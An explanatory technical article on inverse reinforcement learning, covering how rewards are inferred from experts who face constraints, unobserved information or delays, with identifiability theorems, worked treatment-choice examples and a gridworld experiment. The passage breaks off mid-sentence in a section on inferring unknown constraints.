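# Inferring rewards from experts who are constrained or whose recorded behaviour is incomplete or delayed

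## How a reward is inferred, and where constraints, gaps and delays enter

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning for inferring what a person or machine is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) follows convention in calling the observed party the expert and the party drawing the inference the learner. The learner represents what the expert wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. In an early and well-known application, researchers inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight from recorded data, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

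Inferring the true reward matters more for some uses than for others. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a learner who only wants to imitate the expert can use a wrong reward, as long as it helps produce the right behaviour. A learner who wants to know the expert's preferences needs the true reward, and so does one who wants to predict what the expert will do under new conditions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) argues the latter using a point from the economist Robert Lucas, that decision rules change with circumstances, so a pattern fitted to old behaviour fails. For example, a doctor's prescriptions during a drug shortage are a poor guide to what that doctor will prescribe after it ends.

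Standard IRL assumes that the expert could choose any action on the learner's list, that the expert saw the current state, and that the record is complete. Arora and Doshi's formal definition of the problem includes the last assumption by requiring perfectly observed demonstrations.

### The decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a taxi driver, the states might be road junctions and the actions turns, and the reward might fall with every minute on the road. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the driver got there. A policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$,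 gives the probability of each action in each state.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward from the expert's policy or a sample of the expert's trajectories (sequences of states and actions), given the rest of the Markov decision process (MDP).

A learner cannot infer an expert's reward from behaviour without a further assumption. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, every action is optimal, so any behaviour fits. The learner therefore needs a behavioural model, a rule that links rewards to behaviour. The simplest rule is that the expert always takes an optimal action. If the expert sometimes chooses one option and sometimes another in the same situation, this rule implies that the two are exactly tied, and how often the expert picks each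 one gives no information about the reward.

### The maximum-entropy model

Most of the methods in this field use a softer rule, in which the expert picks better options exponentially more often than worse ones:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the full worth of an action, its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads:

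$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

The expert almost always takes the best action when the temperature $\lambda$ is near zero, and chooses almost at random when it is large. Cao and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the expert maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy, or unpredictability, of the choices.

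The name comes from an earlier derivation of much the same model. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues considered all probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's average behaviour on some chosen features, and took the one with the highest entropy. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is then proportional to $\exp(w^{\top}f(\tau))$, where $f$ counts the features and $w$ holds the reward weights (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). In *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Arora, Doshi and Banerjee favour this distribution because the learner assumes nothing beyond the averages it has to match.

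Skalse and Abate offer a modest defence of the assumption that people behave like this. In their example, a traveller can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several connections. A perfect planner might take the faster route, but a fallible one has reason to avoid a plan that one missed connection would ruin. The entropy term roughly captures that caution. Skalse and Abate also say that the true relation between preferences and behaviour is far more complicated than any of the standard models.

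For the learner the great convenience is that the formula inverts. Divide the probability of one action by that of another, take logarithms, and the denominator drops out:

$$Q(s,B)-Q(s,A)=\lambda\,\ln\frac{\pi(B\mid s)}{\pi(A\mid s)}$$

### An expert who takes A 25% of the time

Suppose a data set holds many one-off choices between two options, and the expert takes A in 25% of them and B in 75%. These figures follow a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026), in which doctors choose between treatments A and B.

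Each choice ends the matter, so there is no future to value and $Q$ is just the reward. Write $g$ for the reward gap in favour of B, and set the temperature to 1. The model then gives B a probability of $1/(1+e^{-g})$. The data are most likely when that probability equals the observed share, 0.75, which happens at

$$g=\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}=\ln 3\approx 1.10$$

On the standard reading, B is worth 1.10 units more than A, and the expert chooses A a quarter of the time because of random noise. This gap is measured relative to the randomness of the expert's choices, called the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the same shares would imply a gap of 2.20, and the shares alone don't determine which temperature is right.

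More data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't show the learner whether the estimated gap of 1.10 describes the expert's preference. With 100 choices, a conventional 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.65 to 1.55; with 10,000, it runs from about 1.05 to 1.14. Four other histories produce exactly the same 25/75 split from a different true reward: a limit on the expert's options, a gap in the record, a fact that only the expert saw, and a signal that reached the expert late.

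### Which rewards fit the same behaviour

Even when the standard reading is right, the expert's behaviour does not fully determine the reward. Identifiability is the extent to which perfect knowledge of that behaviour would determine it. The 25/75 data determine only the difference between the rewards for A and B, so rewards of 0 for A and 1.10 for B fit exactly as well as 5 and 6.10.

Cao and colleagues give the general answer for the maximum-entropy model. Pick any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. There is then exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its value function:

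$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]+v(s)$$

The reason is that with $n$ states and $k$ actions the reward has $nk$ entries, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ entries free, one per state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the result for problems that end after a fixed number of steps. If there is only one step, the middle term vanishes and the rewards are $\ln 0.25\approx-1.39$ for A and $\ln 0.75\approx-0.29$ for B, plus any constant, so the gap is again 1.10.

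When a choice also affects the future, the expert's behaviour determines the gap in full worth between two treatments, but not how much of that gap comes from immediate reward and how much from future value. Suppose a patient's future is worth 2 units more after treatment A than after B, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The 25/75 split still fixes the gap in full worth at 1.10, but the immediate reward of B must now exceed that of A by $1.10+0.9\times 2=2.90$.

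Changes that use this freedom are usually called potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns a potential $\Phi(s)$ to every state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward of each move from $s$ to $s'$. If a corridor has potential 10, all other states have potential 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a robot gains 9 on entering the corridor and loses 10 on leaving it one step later. That loss is also 9 after discounting, so the detour's total discounted reward is unchanged. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that potential shaping never alters which policies are optimal. The terms in $v$ in Cao and colleagues' formula are potential shaping with $\Phi=-v$.

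Skalse and Abate prove that, under the maximum-entropy model, the rewards consistent with an expert's behaviour differ only by potential shaping and by redistribution of reward among possible next states that keeps its expected value. All of these rewards rank policies in the same order as the true reward in the environment where the data arose, but they may not do so in a new environment. Cao and colleagues show that this guarantee can be recovered by observing behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, which determines the reward up to a constant. All of these results assume that the expert follows the model.

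One more concept is useful for the methods to come. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$\mu(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

An expert who faced the A-or-B choice repeatedly forever, with $\gamma=0.9$, would have an occupancy of 2.5 on A and 7.5 on B. A policy's expected total reward is the sum over all pairs of each pair's occupancy times its reward. Replacing rewards with costs in this sum gives the policy's expected total cost.

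### From the reward to the data set

Four steps separate what the expert wants from the data the learner receives. The expert has certain options, has certain information when choosing, and acts; then a sensor, a clerk or a database records part of what happened. The standard reading of the 25/75 data assumes that none of these steps hides or distorts what the expert wants.

Constraints limit the options an expert can choose from. A taxi driver does not turn the wrong way into a one-way street, even if that route would be shorter. A learner whose map lacks the one-way sign will wrongly infer that the driver dislikes the street. Constraints can also limit totals instead of ruling out particular actions. In a constrained decision problem, the expert maximises reward while keeping expected costs, such as fuel or toxicity, below set limits.

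Delay can mean that an expert acts on outdated information. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) defines a fixed observation delay of $\Delta$ steps to mean that the agent at time $t$ sees the state from time $t-\Delta$. People who operate robots remotely face this kind of delay. In *Inverse Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024) give remote surgery and underwater exploration as examples, though their own experiments are simulated. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) adds robots in space, where delay is unavoidable. Delay can also come from inattention. The latter paper is mainly about humans who supervise a robot and step in when it errs. Attentive supervisors react promptly, while distracted ones react only to critical errors or not at all.

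A delay can also occur at the third step, between the command and its execution. Zhan and colleagues cite a proof that delayed observations and delayed actions are mathematically equivalent, so one treatment covers both. Delayed rewards are a different problem, which researchers have studied far more.

The last step, recording, can leave out a variable entirely or skip a stretch of time. In a spreadsheet with one row per time step, these are a missing column and a run of missing rows. Missing columns are typical of clinical databases. In an example from Benac and colleagues, doctors choose each patient's treatment based on blood pressure, but the data set contains only the treatments.

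Rows are often missing from a record because whatever is being tracked moves out of range. Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, motivate their method with vehicles that have intermittent GPS signals, and test it on real taxi trajectories from a road network with thousands of links. Robots also miss data when something blocks their view, which the literature calls occlusion. Arora and colleagues simulate a robot that watches patrolling robots from a fixed spot, sees everything inside its sensor's area and nothing outside it, and must learn the patrollers' habits well enough to get past them undetected. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) describes a version with physical robots, in which the watcher also uses a microphone to listen for the patroller when it is out of sight.

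### What the expert missed, and what only the learner missed

Information can be missing in two ways that call for opposite corrections. Either the expert did not know something when choosing, or the expert knew it and the learner does not. Arora and Doshi discuss both under the heading of imperfect observation but separate the methods. Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim built theirs for an expert who senses the state imperfectly and acts on a belief, a set of probabilities over the possible states. The occlusion methods that began with Kenneth Bogert and Prashant Doshi are for an expert who sees everything and a learner who does not. Benac and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, where they limit their subject to information that the doctors saw but the data lack, excluding information that was missing from both.

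In the treatment data, the meaning of the 1.10 figure depends on whether the doctors knew each patient's blood pressure. If nobody measured it, the doctors could not have tailored the treatment to it, so the standard reading still holds and 1.10 is the gap in expected reward averaged over all patients. If the doctors measured it but the database left it out, the 25/75 split is the same, but 1.10 may not describe any decision that a doctor faced, since each doctor knew their patient's blood pressure.

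When the expert lacked the information, the learner has to model the expert's decision as based on what the expert could have believed about the true state, not on the state itself. When only the learner lacks it, the expert's decision problem is unchanged, and the learner has to reason over what the missing part could contain. A learner who overlooks what the expert saw will mistake skilled, consistent choices for noise. The learner will also infer preferences the expert doesn't have if it assumes the expert knew more than they did. For example, if an operator steers around an obstacle that the robot passed two seconds ago, a learner that assumes the operator knew this would infer a preference for detours.

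Delay makes it especially easy to confuse what the expert knew with what the log records, because the state paired with each action can depend on which machine kept the log. The demonstrations Zhan and colleagues study pair each action with the old state the expert was looking at. A log kept aboard the robot could instead pair the same action with the robot's true state at that moment, which the expert had not yet seen. The robot's log describes what the robot did more accurately, but a learner that takes it at face value will use information the expert didn't have.

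## Recovering a reward when the constraints are known

Suppose the hospital behind the 25/75 data has enough of treatment B for only three-quarters of its patients. Doctors who want to give B more often than that will give it to exactly 75%, and a learner unaware of the limit will mistake rationing for a mild preference. If the learner knows about the limit, it can treat the estimated reward gap of 1.10 as a lower bound, but the data provide no upper bound.

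Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) give the general theory in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the learner knows every constraint on the expert and infers only the reward. According to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, researchers studying constrained experts usually take the reward as given and infer the constraint instead.

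### The constrained decision problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem in which actions have costs as well as rewards, and each type of cost has a limit. For a taxi driver, the cost of a turn might be the fuel it uses. The expert solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\Psi_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b_i$$

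where $\Psi_i$ is the $i$-th cost, $b_i$ is its limit and $H$ is the entropy of the expert's choices. The factor $1-\gamma$ turns a discounted total into a weighted average, so $b_i$ is a limit on the average cost per step.

Liu and colleagues distinguish hard constraints from soft ones by the size of this limit. A constraint is hard when the limit equals the lowest achievable cost, usually zero, so the expert can never take a costly action. With a higher limit the constraint is soft, and the expert can take even very costly actions if they are rare enough to keep the average cost within the limit.

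A known hard constraint needs little theory. If an action is forbidden in some state, the learner removes it from that state's options and applies the maximum-entropy formula to the rest. The removed action's reward stays unknown because it has no effect on the expert's behaviour. The theorems of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour apply to soft constraints, because they assume that some policy keeps every cost below its limit while giving every action a positive probability. No policy can do this under a hard constraint, since the forbidden action must have probability zero.

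Soft constraints are awkward to analyse in terms of policies, because a change of policy in one state alters how often the expert reaches the others. Occupancy measures remove this difficulty. Multiply the occupancy measure by $1-\gamma$ so that its entries add up to 1; the values of 2.5 and 7.5 for the endlessly repeated A-or-B choice then become 0.25 and 0.75. The average reward is now $r^\top\mu$ and the average cost is $\Psi_i^\top\mu$, both simple weighted sums. An occupancy measure $\mu$ is achievable if the visits to every state balance:

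$$\sum_a\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\nu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a')$$

The left side counts visits to state $s$. The right side adds up the occasions on which the expert starts there, with probability $\nu_0(s)$, and those on which the expert arrives from somewhere else. Write $\mathcal M$ for the set of achievable occupancy measures and $\mathcal F$ for those that also respect the limits. The expert's problem becomes

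$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal F}\ r^\top\mu-f(\mu)$$

where $f(\mu)$ is $-\lambda$ times the average entropy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that $f$ is strictly convex, so the problem has exactly one solution. Dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives back the policy.

### Why a constrained expert looks like a free one

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's first example produces the 25/75 split exactly. It has one state, a reward of 0 for A and 2 for B, and a temperature of 1, and the expert may choose B at most 75% of the time. Without the cap, the expert would choose B with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx0.88$, so the cap lowers the probability to 0.75.

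To see why the expert goes right up to the limit, let $p$ be the share of B. Shifting a little more of the choice from A to B improves the expert's objective at the rate

$$2-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The 2 is the extra reward, and the logarithm is the entropy lost as the choices become more one-sided. The rate falls to zero at $p=0.88$, where an unconstrained expert stops. At $p=0.75$ the rate is still $2-1.10=0.90$, so the expert would gain from choosing B more often, but the cap prevents it.

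This 0.90 is the constraint's multiplier, $\xi^*$, which measures how fast the expert's objective would rise if the limit were loosened. It can also replace the cap as a penalty on each choice of B. Subtracting it lowers the reward for B from 2 to 1.10, and an expert with that reward and no cap chooses B 75% of the time.

The same substitution works in any CMDP that meets the assumptions. Let $\mathrm{RL}_{\mathcal F}(r)$ be the behaviour of a constrained expert with reward $r$, and $\mathrm{RL}_{\mathcal M}(r)$ that of an unconstrained one. Then

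$$\mathrm{RL}_{\mathcal F}(r)=\mathrm{RL}_{\mathcal M}(r-\Psi\xi^*)$$

This result follows from strong duality, a standard property of convex problems. It lets the learner replace the limits with the multipliers $\xi\ge0$ that minimise the expert's best achievable objective. A limit that the expert does not reach has a multiplier of zero. If the cap on B were 90%, for example, the expert's preferred 88% would fall below it, so the multiplier would be zero and the standard method would recover the true gap of 2.

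The equivalence depends on some randomness in the expert's choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this with a perfectly optimal expert who faces the same cap and has rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B. This expert also takes B 75% of the time, the most the cap allows, because B is always better. The multiplier is now 1, so both modified rewards are 0. Every split is then optimal, including splits that break the cap.

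### Which rewards fit a constrained expert

The learner's task is to find rewards under which the expert did as well as the limits allowed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write this as

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal F}\ r^\top(\mu-\mu^E)-f(\mu)$$

where $\mu^E$ is the expert's occupancy measure and $\mathcal R$ is the reward class, meaning all the rewards that the learner is willing to consider. For each candidate reward, the inner step finds the best behaviour within the limits. The outer step then picks the candidates for which the expert falls least short of that best behaviour. If the class contains any reward that makes the expert optimal, the solutions are exactly the rewards that do so. Otherwise the procedure returns the reward with the smallest shortfall.

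For the treatment data, the shortfalls are as follows.

| Candidate gap in favour of B | Shortfall if the learner includes the cap | Shortfall if the learner ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (the true gap) | 0 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.236 |

A learner who ignores the cap accepts only a gap of 1.10, which is not the true gap. Including the cap lets the learner accept the true gap, but also every other gap of at least 1.10, such as 3 or 300.

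Theorem 4.5 of the paper gives the complete set of rewards for any constrained expert. An occupancy measure $\mu$ within the limits is optimal for a reward $r$ if and only if

$$r\in\partial f(\mu)+\mathcal U+\mathcal C(\mu)+\mathcal E(\mu)$$

In the maximum-entropy model, the first term is essentially $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the log-probabilities in Cao and colleagues' formula. $\mathcal U$ contains all the potential-shaping changes. $\mathcal C(\mu)$ contains the costs of the active constraints, each multiplied by any nonnegative number. $\mathcal E(\mu)$ contains reductions in the reward of actions the expert never takes, and it disappears in the maximum-entropy model because every action has positive probability. If no constraints are active, $\mathcal C(\mu)$ disappears too, leaving Cao and colleagues' result.

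Mathematicians call a set like $\mathcal C(\mu)$ a cone because it extends forever in some directions but not in the opposite ones. In the treatment data, the log-probabilities give rewards of −1.39 for A and −0.29 for B, a gap of 1.10. Shaping adds the same constant to both rewards, so it doesn't change the gap. Because the cap is active, the learner can also add any $c\ge0$ to the reward for B alone, which makes the gap $1.10+c$. Raising the reward for B has no effect on an expert who already chooses B as often as the cap permits. But if the gap fell below 1.10, the expert would choose B less than 75% of the time and would no longer be at the limit. The true gap corresponds to $c=0.90$, which is the multiplier.

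The direction of the error depends on which treatment the hospital limits. Suppose it instead limits A to 25% of patients. The learner can then add any $c\ge0$ to the reward for A, so the gap in favour of B is $1.10-c$ and may be negative. For example, doctors for whom A is worth 2 more than B would give A to 88% of patients without the cap and to 25% with it. The learner therefore can't tell from the same data which treatment the doctors prefer, whereas it could tell that they prefer B if the cap were on B.

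When there are many states, the cone adds an entire cost function at once. If a taxi driver's fuel limit is active, the learner can add any positive multiple of fuel consumption to the driver's reward. The recorded behaviour then fits a driver who enjoys burning fuel just as well as one who only wants to reach passengers quickly. Other active limits can add more such directions.

A constraint can be active without changing the expert's behaviour. Doctors with a true gap of exactly 1.10 would choose B 75% of the time with or without the cap. An extra cone can also appear without a safety limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the entropy term with half the squared length of $\mu$ and remove the cap. An expert with rewards of 0 for A and 2 for B then always chooses B, and lowering A's reward by any amount wouldn't change that. So even for unconstrained experts, recovering the reward up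 to potential shaping depends on assuming the right kind of randomness.

### Predicting behaviour under new limits or dynamics

In this example, the ambiguity causes wrong predictions if the limit on B is loosened, but not if it is tightened. If the hospital buys enough of B for everyone, doctors with the true gap of 2 will give it to 88% of patients. A learner that inferred a gap of 1.10 predicts 75%, and one that inferred a gap of 5, which fits the capped data equally well, predicts over 99%. If the supply instead shrinks to cover 60% of patients, all three gaps lead to the correct prediction of 60%, as long as the learner applies the new cap.

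Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that IRL generalises to a set of new conditions if, under each condition, all the rewards that fit the original behaviour lead to the same behaviour. Their Theorem 4.12 covers all possible limits together with all dynamics in some neighbourhood of the original ones, however small. It assumes that the expert gives every action a positive probability, as in the maximum-entropy model. IRL then generalises to these conditions if and only if the original behaviour determines the reward up to a constant.

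One half of the proof is easy, since adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the other half by first loosening the constraints until none is active, which leaves potential shaping as the only possible ambiguity. They then show that every neighbourhood contains two sets of dynamics for which the only shared shaping changes are constants. A reward that differs from the true reward by anything other than a constant therefore leads to the wrong behaviour under at least one of them.

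The cancellation that makes potential shaping harmless depends on where each action leads. In the earlier example, the patient's future was worth 2 more after A, so B's immediate reward had to exceed A's by 2.90 to produce the 25/75 split. A learner who treated the two futures as equal would set the immediate gap at 1.10 and fit the data just as well. If better follow-up care then made the futures equal, the doctors would choose B about 95% of the time, but the learner would still predict 75%.

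If the learner allows every possible reward and there is more than one state, the ambiguity from shaping alone is enough to prevent generalisation in this strict sense. The learner can avoid this by considering fewer rewards. Suppose the reward must be a weighted sum of chosen features, $r=\Phi w$, such as passengers delivered and minutes spent waiting. Let $\Xi=[E-\gamma P_0,\Psi]$ be the matrix whose columns generate all shaping changes under the original dynamics $P_0$ and all the costs; $E$ is the matrix that copies a state's potential to each of its actions. Proposition 4.14 guarantees that only the true reward fits if that reward is in the class and

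$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi,\Xi]=\operatorname{rank}\Phi+\operatorname{rank}\Xi$$

Rank is the number of independent directions, so the condition requires that no combination of shaping and costs has the same effect as changing the feature weights. It fails if fuel consumption is both one of the taxi driver's reward features and the limited cost.

No choice of features can meet the condition in the treatment example, because a reward with one state and two actions has only two independent directions. A constant shift takes up one and the cost of B takes up the other, leaving none for a feature. In larger problems the condition is easy to check, but only if the learner knows the dynamics and the costs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest that learning from several experts who face different dynamics and limits may reduce the need for that knowledge.

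### Learning from a finite sample

The results so far assume that the learner knows the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Theorem 5.1 gives an amount of data that is enough to come close. It considers rewards $\Phi w$ in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, with $d$ features no larger than $R$ in size. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned behaviour scores within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's on the true objective if the learner has $N$ trajectories of $T$ steps, where

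$$N=\left\lceil\frac{32R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}\right\rceil,\qquad T=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(\varepsilon/8R)}{\ln\gamma}\right\rceil$$

With $R=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $d=10$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this comes to about 19,200 trajectories of 42 steps each, or about 800,000 recorded choices. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of trajectories. Increasing the number of features from 10 to 1,000 raises it only to about 33,900.

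The length $T$ limits the error from cutting trajectories short, and $N$ limits the sampling error. Both are worst-case figures, so a typical problem may need far less data. Even with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the guarantee is loose. At a temperature of 1, it allows the average distance between the learned and true policies to be as large as $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\approx0.45$, which in a two-option problem is an error of 22 percentage points in the share of B. Under the same formula, reducing that error to 5 points would take about 7.7 million trajectories.

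The theorem guarantees good behaviour under the original limits, but not an accurate reward. In the treatment example, the observed share of B among 100 patients will rarely be exactly 75%, even if the doctors are at the cap. If the observed share is 70%, the min-max procedure returns a single gap of $\ln(0.70/0.30)\approx0.85$, as though the cap had played no part. If it is 80%, the sample exceeds the cap and the fit keeps improving as the gap grows, so the estimate rises to the largest gap the learner permits. Under the cap, the two rewards lead to B being given to 70% and 75% of patients, which is roughly right, but neither estimate is informative about the true gap of 2.

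A learner with a small sample therefore does better to check whether the observed share is close enough to the limit for the constraint to be active. If it is, it makes sense to report a lower bound. For 100 patients with an observed share of 75%, the interval given earlier puts that bound at about 0.65.

A later paper, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024), examines how finite samples affect transfer, though for unconstrained experts. It shows that a reward recovered from approximate data can be badly wrong even when exact data would determine it up to a constant. In the paper's example, the expert earns a reward for being in one of two states, but its actions have little or no influence on the next state in either training environment. The expert therefore has almost no reason to prefer one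 action to another, and a reward with the opposite sign fits nearly as well as the true one. A policy trained on the reversed reward performs poorly in a new environment where actions do determine the next state.

They therefore replace the yes-or-no rank test with principal angles, which measure how much the directions of the shaping changes in one environment differ from those in another. A reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to new dynamics if the largest of these angles is small. Learning from two experts in sufficiently different environments allows transfer to any dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants in these worst-case bounds tend to be large. One factor in their two-expert bound for the maximum-entropy model is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, when $\gamma=0.9$ and both the largest reward and the temperature are 1. *Inferring Transferable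 Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same angles to design environments for an experiment, including some where rewards should transfer equally well between all pairs.

The bounds in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper don't directly apply to an expert who has reached a limit. They rely on the fact that if two rewards both make an unconstrained expert's behaviour nearly optimal, the rewards must be close to each other, apart from shaping. Under the cap on B, however, the doctors' behaviour is exactly optimal whether the gap is 1.10 or 100.

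### The gridworld comparison

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their 2023 theory on a simulated grid of 36 cells. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and each move has a 90% chance of going as intended and a 10% chance of ending in a random neighbouring cell. The expert's reward is 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere. The expert can spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangles of cells.

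They compared a constrained learner, which is given the rectangles, with an unconstrained one. Each used two reward classes. The smaller class has a weight for each of the 20 boundary cells and satisfies the rank condition. The larger has a weight for every cell and fails the condition because its weights can reproduce the costs, which depend only on the cell.

The constrained algorithm starts with all weights and charges at zero and repeats three updates. First, it subtracts the current charges from the reward and uses the result to improve the policy by one step. It then raises the weights of cells that the expert visits more often than the policy does and lowers the weights of cells that the expert visits less often. Finally, it raises the charge for any limit that the policy exceeds and lowers the charge for any limit that the policy stays under, though never below zero.

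In the main comparison, both learners received the expert's exact occupancy measure. The researchers then computed the best behaviour for each learned reward, with and then without the original limits. In the table, behaviour error is the total absolute difference from the expert's occupancy measure, and shortfall is the loss on the expert's true objective. Entries marked ≈0 are below 0.00001.

| Learner and reward class | Behaviour error, original limits | Shortfall, original limits | Behaviour error, limits lifted | Shortfall, limits lifted |
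|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, boundary cells | ≈0 | ≈0 | ≈0 | ≈0 |
| Constrained, all cells | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| Unconstrained, boundary cells | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Unconstrained, all cells | 0.0093 | 0.010 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

The constrained learner recovered the reward almost perfectly with boundary cells, as expected when the rank condition holds. With all cells the condition fails, so wrong rewards also fit, but the algorithm found one close to the true reward and lost very little when the limits were removed.

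Giving the unconstrained learner a weight for every cell cut its shortfall under the original limits from 0.10 to 0.010, because it could then represent the limits as penalties on the off-limits cells. But those penalties stayed in the reward when the limits were lifted, and its shortfall was then 0.59, about twice the shortfall with the smaller reward class. In theory the larger class can match the expert exactly under the original limits, so the remaining 0.010 probably comes from the numerical procedure.

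A second experiment used between 10 and 10,000 sampled trajectories, each 10,000 steps long, and repeated every setting ten times. Both learners now had a weight for every cell, with a bound on the total size of the weights. The constrained learner's policy error fell towards zero as the data grew, while the unconstrained learner's stayed large. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute the unconstrained learner's error to the bound, which leaves it without a reward that explains the expert's behaviour.

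That setting favours the constrained learner, because the bounds equal the size of the true reward's weights. The true reward just fits, whereas a reward that must also contain penalties will generally need larger weights. Both learners came much closer to the true reward when the bound was on the sum of absolute weights, which favours rewards with few non-zero cells, like the true reward here. The demonstrations all came from a simulated expert who followed the assumed model exactly, so the experiments check the theory and the algorithm but provide no evidence about human experts.

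### When the learner can ignore the constraints

A learner who only wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour can often leave the constraints out, without even knowing the limits. By duality, standard IRL can recover the modified reward $r-\Psi\xi^*$, which leads to the right behaviour as long as the dynamics and the limits stay the same. In the treatment example, a reward gap of 1.10 reproduces the 75% share without accounting for supply.

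This shortcut also works only if the reward class contains the modified reward. Suppose a taxi driver takes slow but economical routes because of a fuel limit, and the learner considers only rewards based on travel time. No such reward explains the slow routes, so the learner will infer that the driver cares little about time or chooses carelessly. The unconstrained learner with boundary cells had the same problem in the gridworld.

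Ignoring the limits does cause harm if the goal is to learn what the expert prefers, or to predict what will happen once a limit is loosened. It is also risky when the dynamics change, even if the limit stays in force, because the modified reward contains a fixed penalty, which doesn't enforce a cap. Suppose better aftercare raises the discounted future value of B by 1 unit while the hospital's supply still covers only 75% of patients. The gap under the modified reward becomes 2.10, and a policy trained on that reward prescribes B to 89% of patients, more than the hospital can supply.

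## Inferring unknown constraints when the reward is known

Suppose a learner knows that treatment B is worth 2 units more than A to the doctors, but knows nothing about the hospital's supply. The maximum-entropy model predicts that unconstrained doctors with this reward gap would give B to 88% of patients, but they gave it to 75%. A cap of 75% on B accounts for the difference exactly. Knowing the reward gap therefore lets the learner infer the cap from the same data that left the gap undetermined when only the cap was known.

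Researchers call this problem inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) or inverse constraint learning. It matters because people often find it easier to state a goal than to list everything that must not happen on the way to it. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that a simple reward usually captures the main task, such as reaching a destination quickly, while the unwritten rules of driving are much harder to specify. Liu and colleagues, in their survey, give the example of merging onto a highway. A small gap between cars is acceptable in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but a driver needs a larger one at high speed or in bad weather.

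Fixing the reward also removes an ambiguity, since many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Most ICRL methods then look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour the reward alone does not.

### Constraints that explain missing behaviour

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer hard constraints from behaviour that is missing from the demonstrations. They start with a nominal model, which contains the known reward but none of the unknown constraints. They combine it with the maximum-entropy model to predict how often an unconstrained expert would take each route.

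Adding a candidate constraint $C$ makes some of those trajectories impossible. Let $p_C$ be the total probability that the nominal model gives them. The remaining trajectories must now account for all the probability, so each becomes more likely by the same factor:

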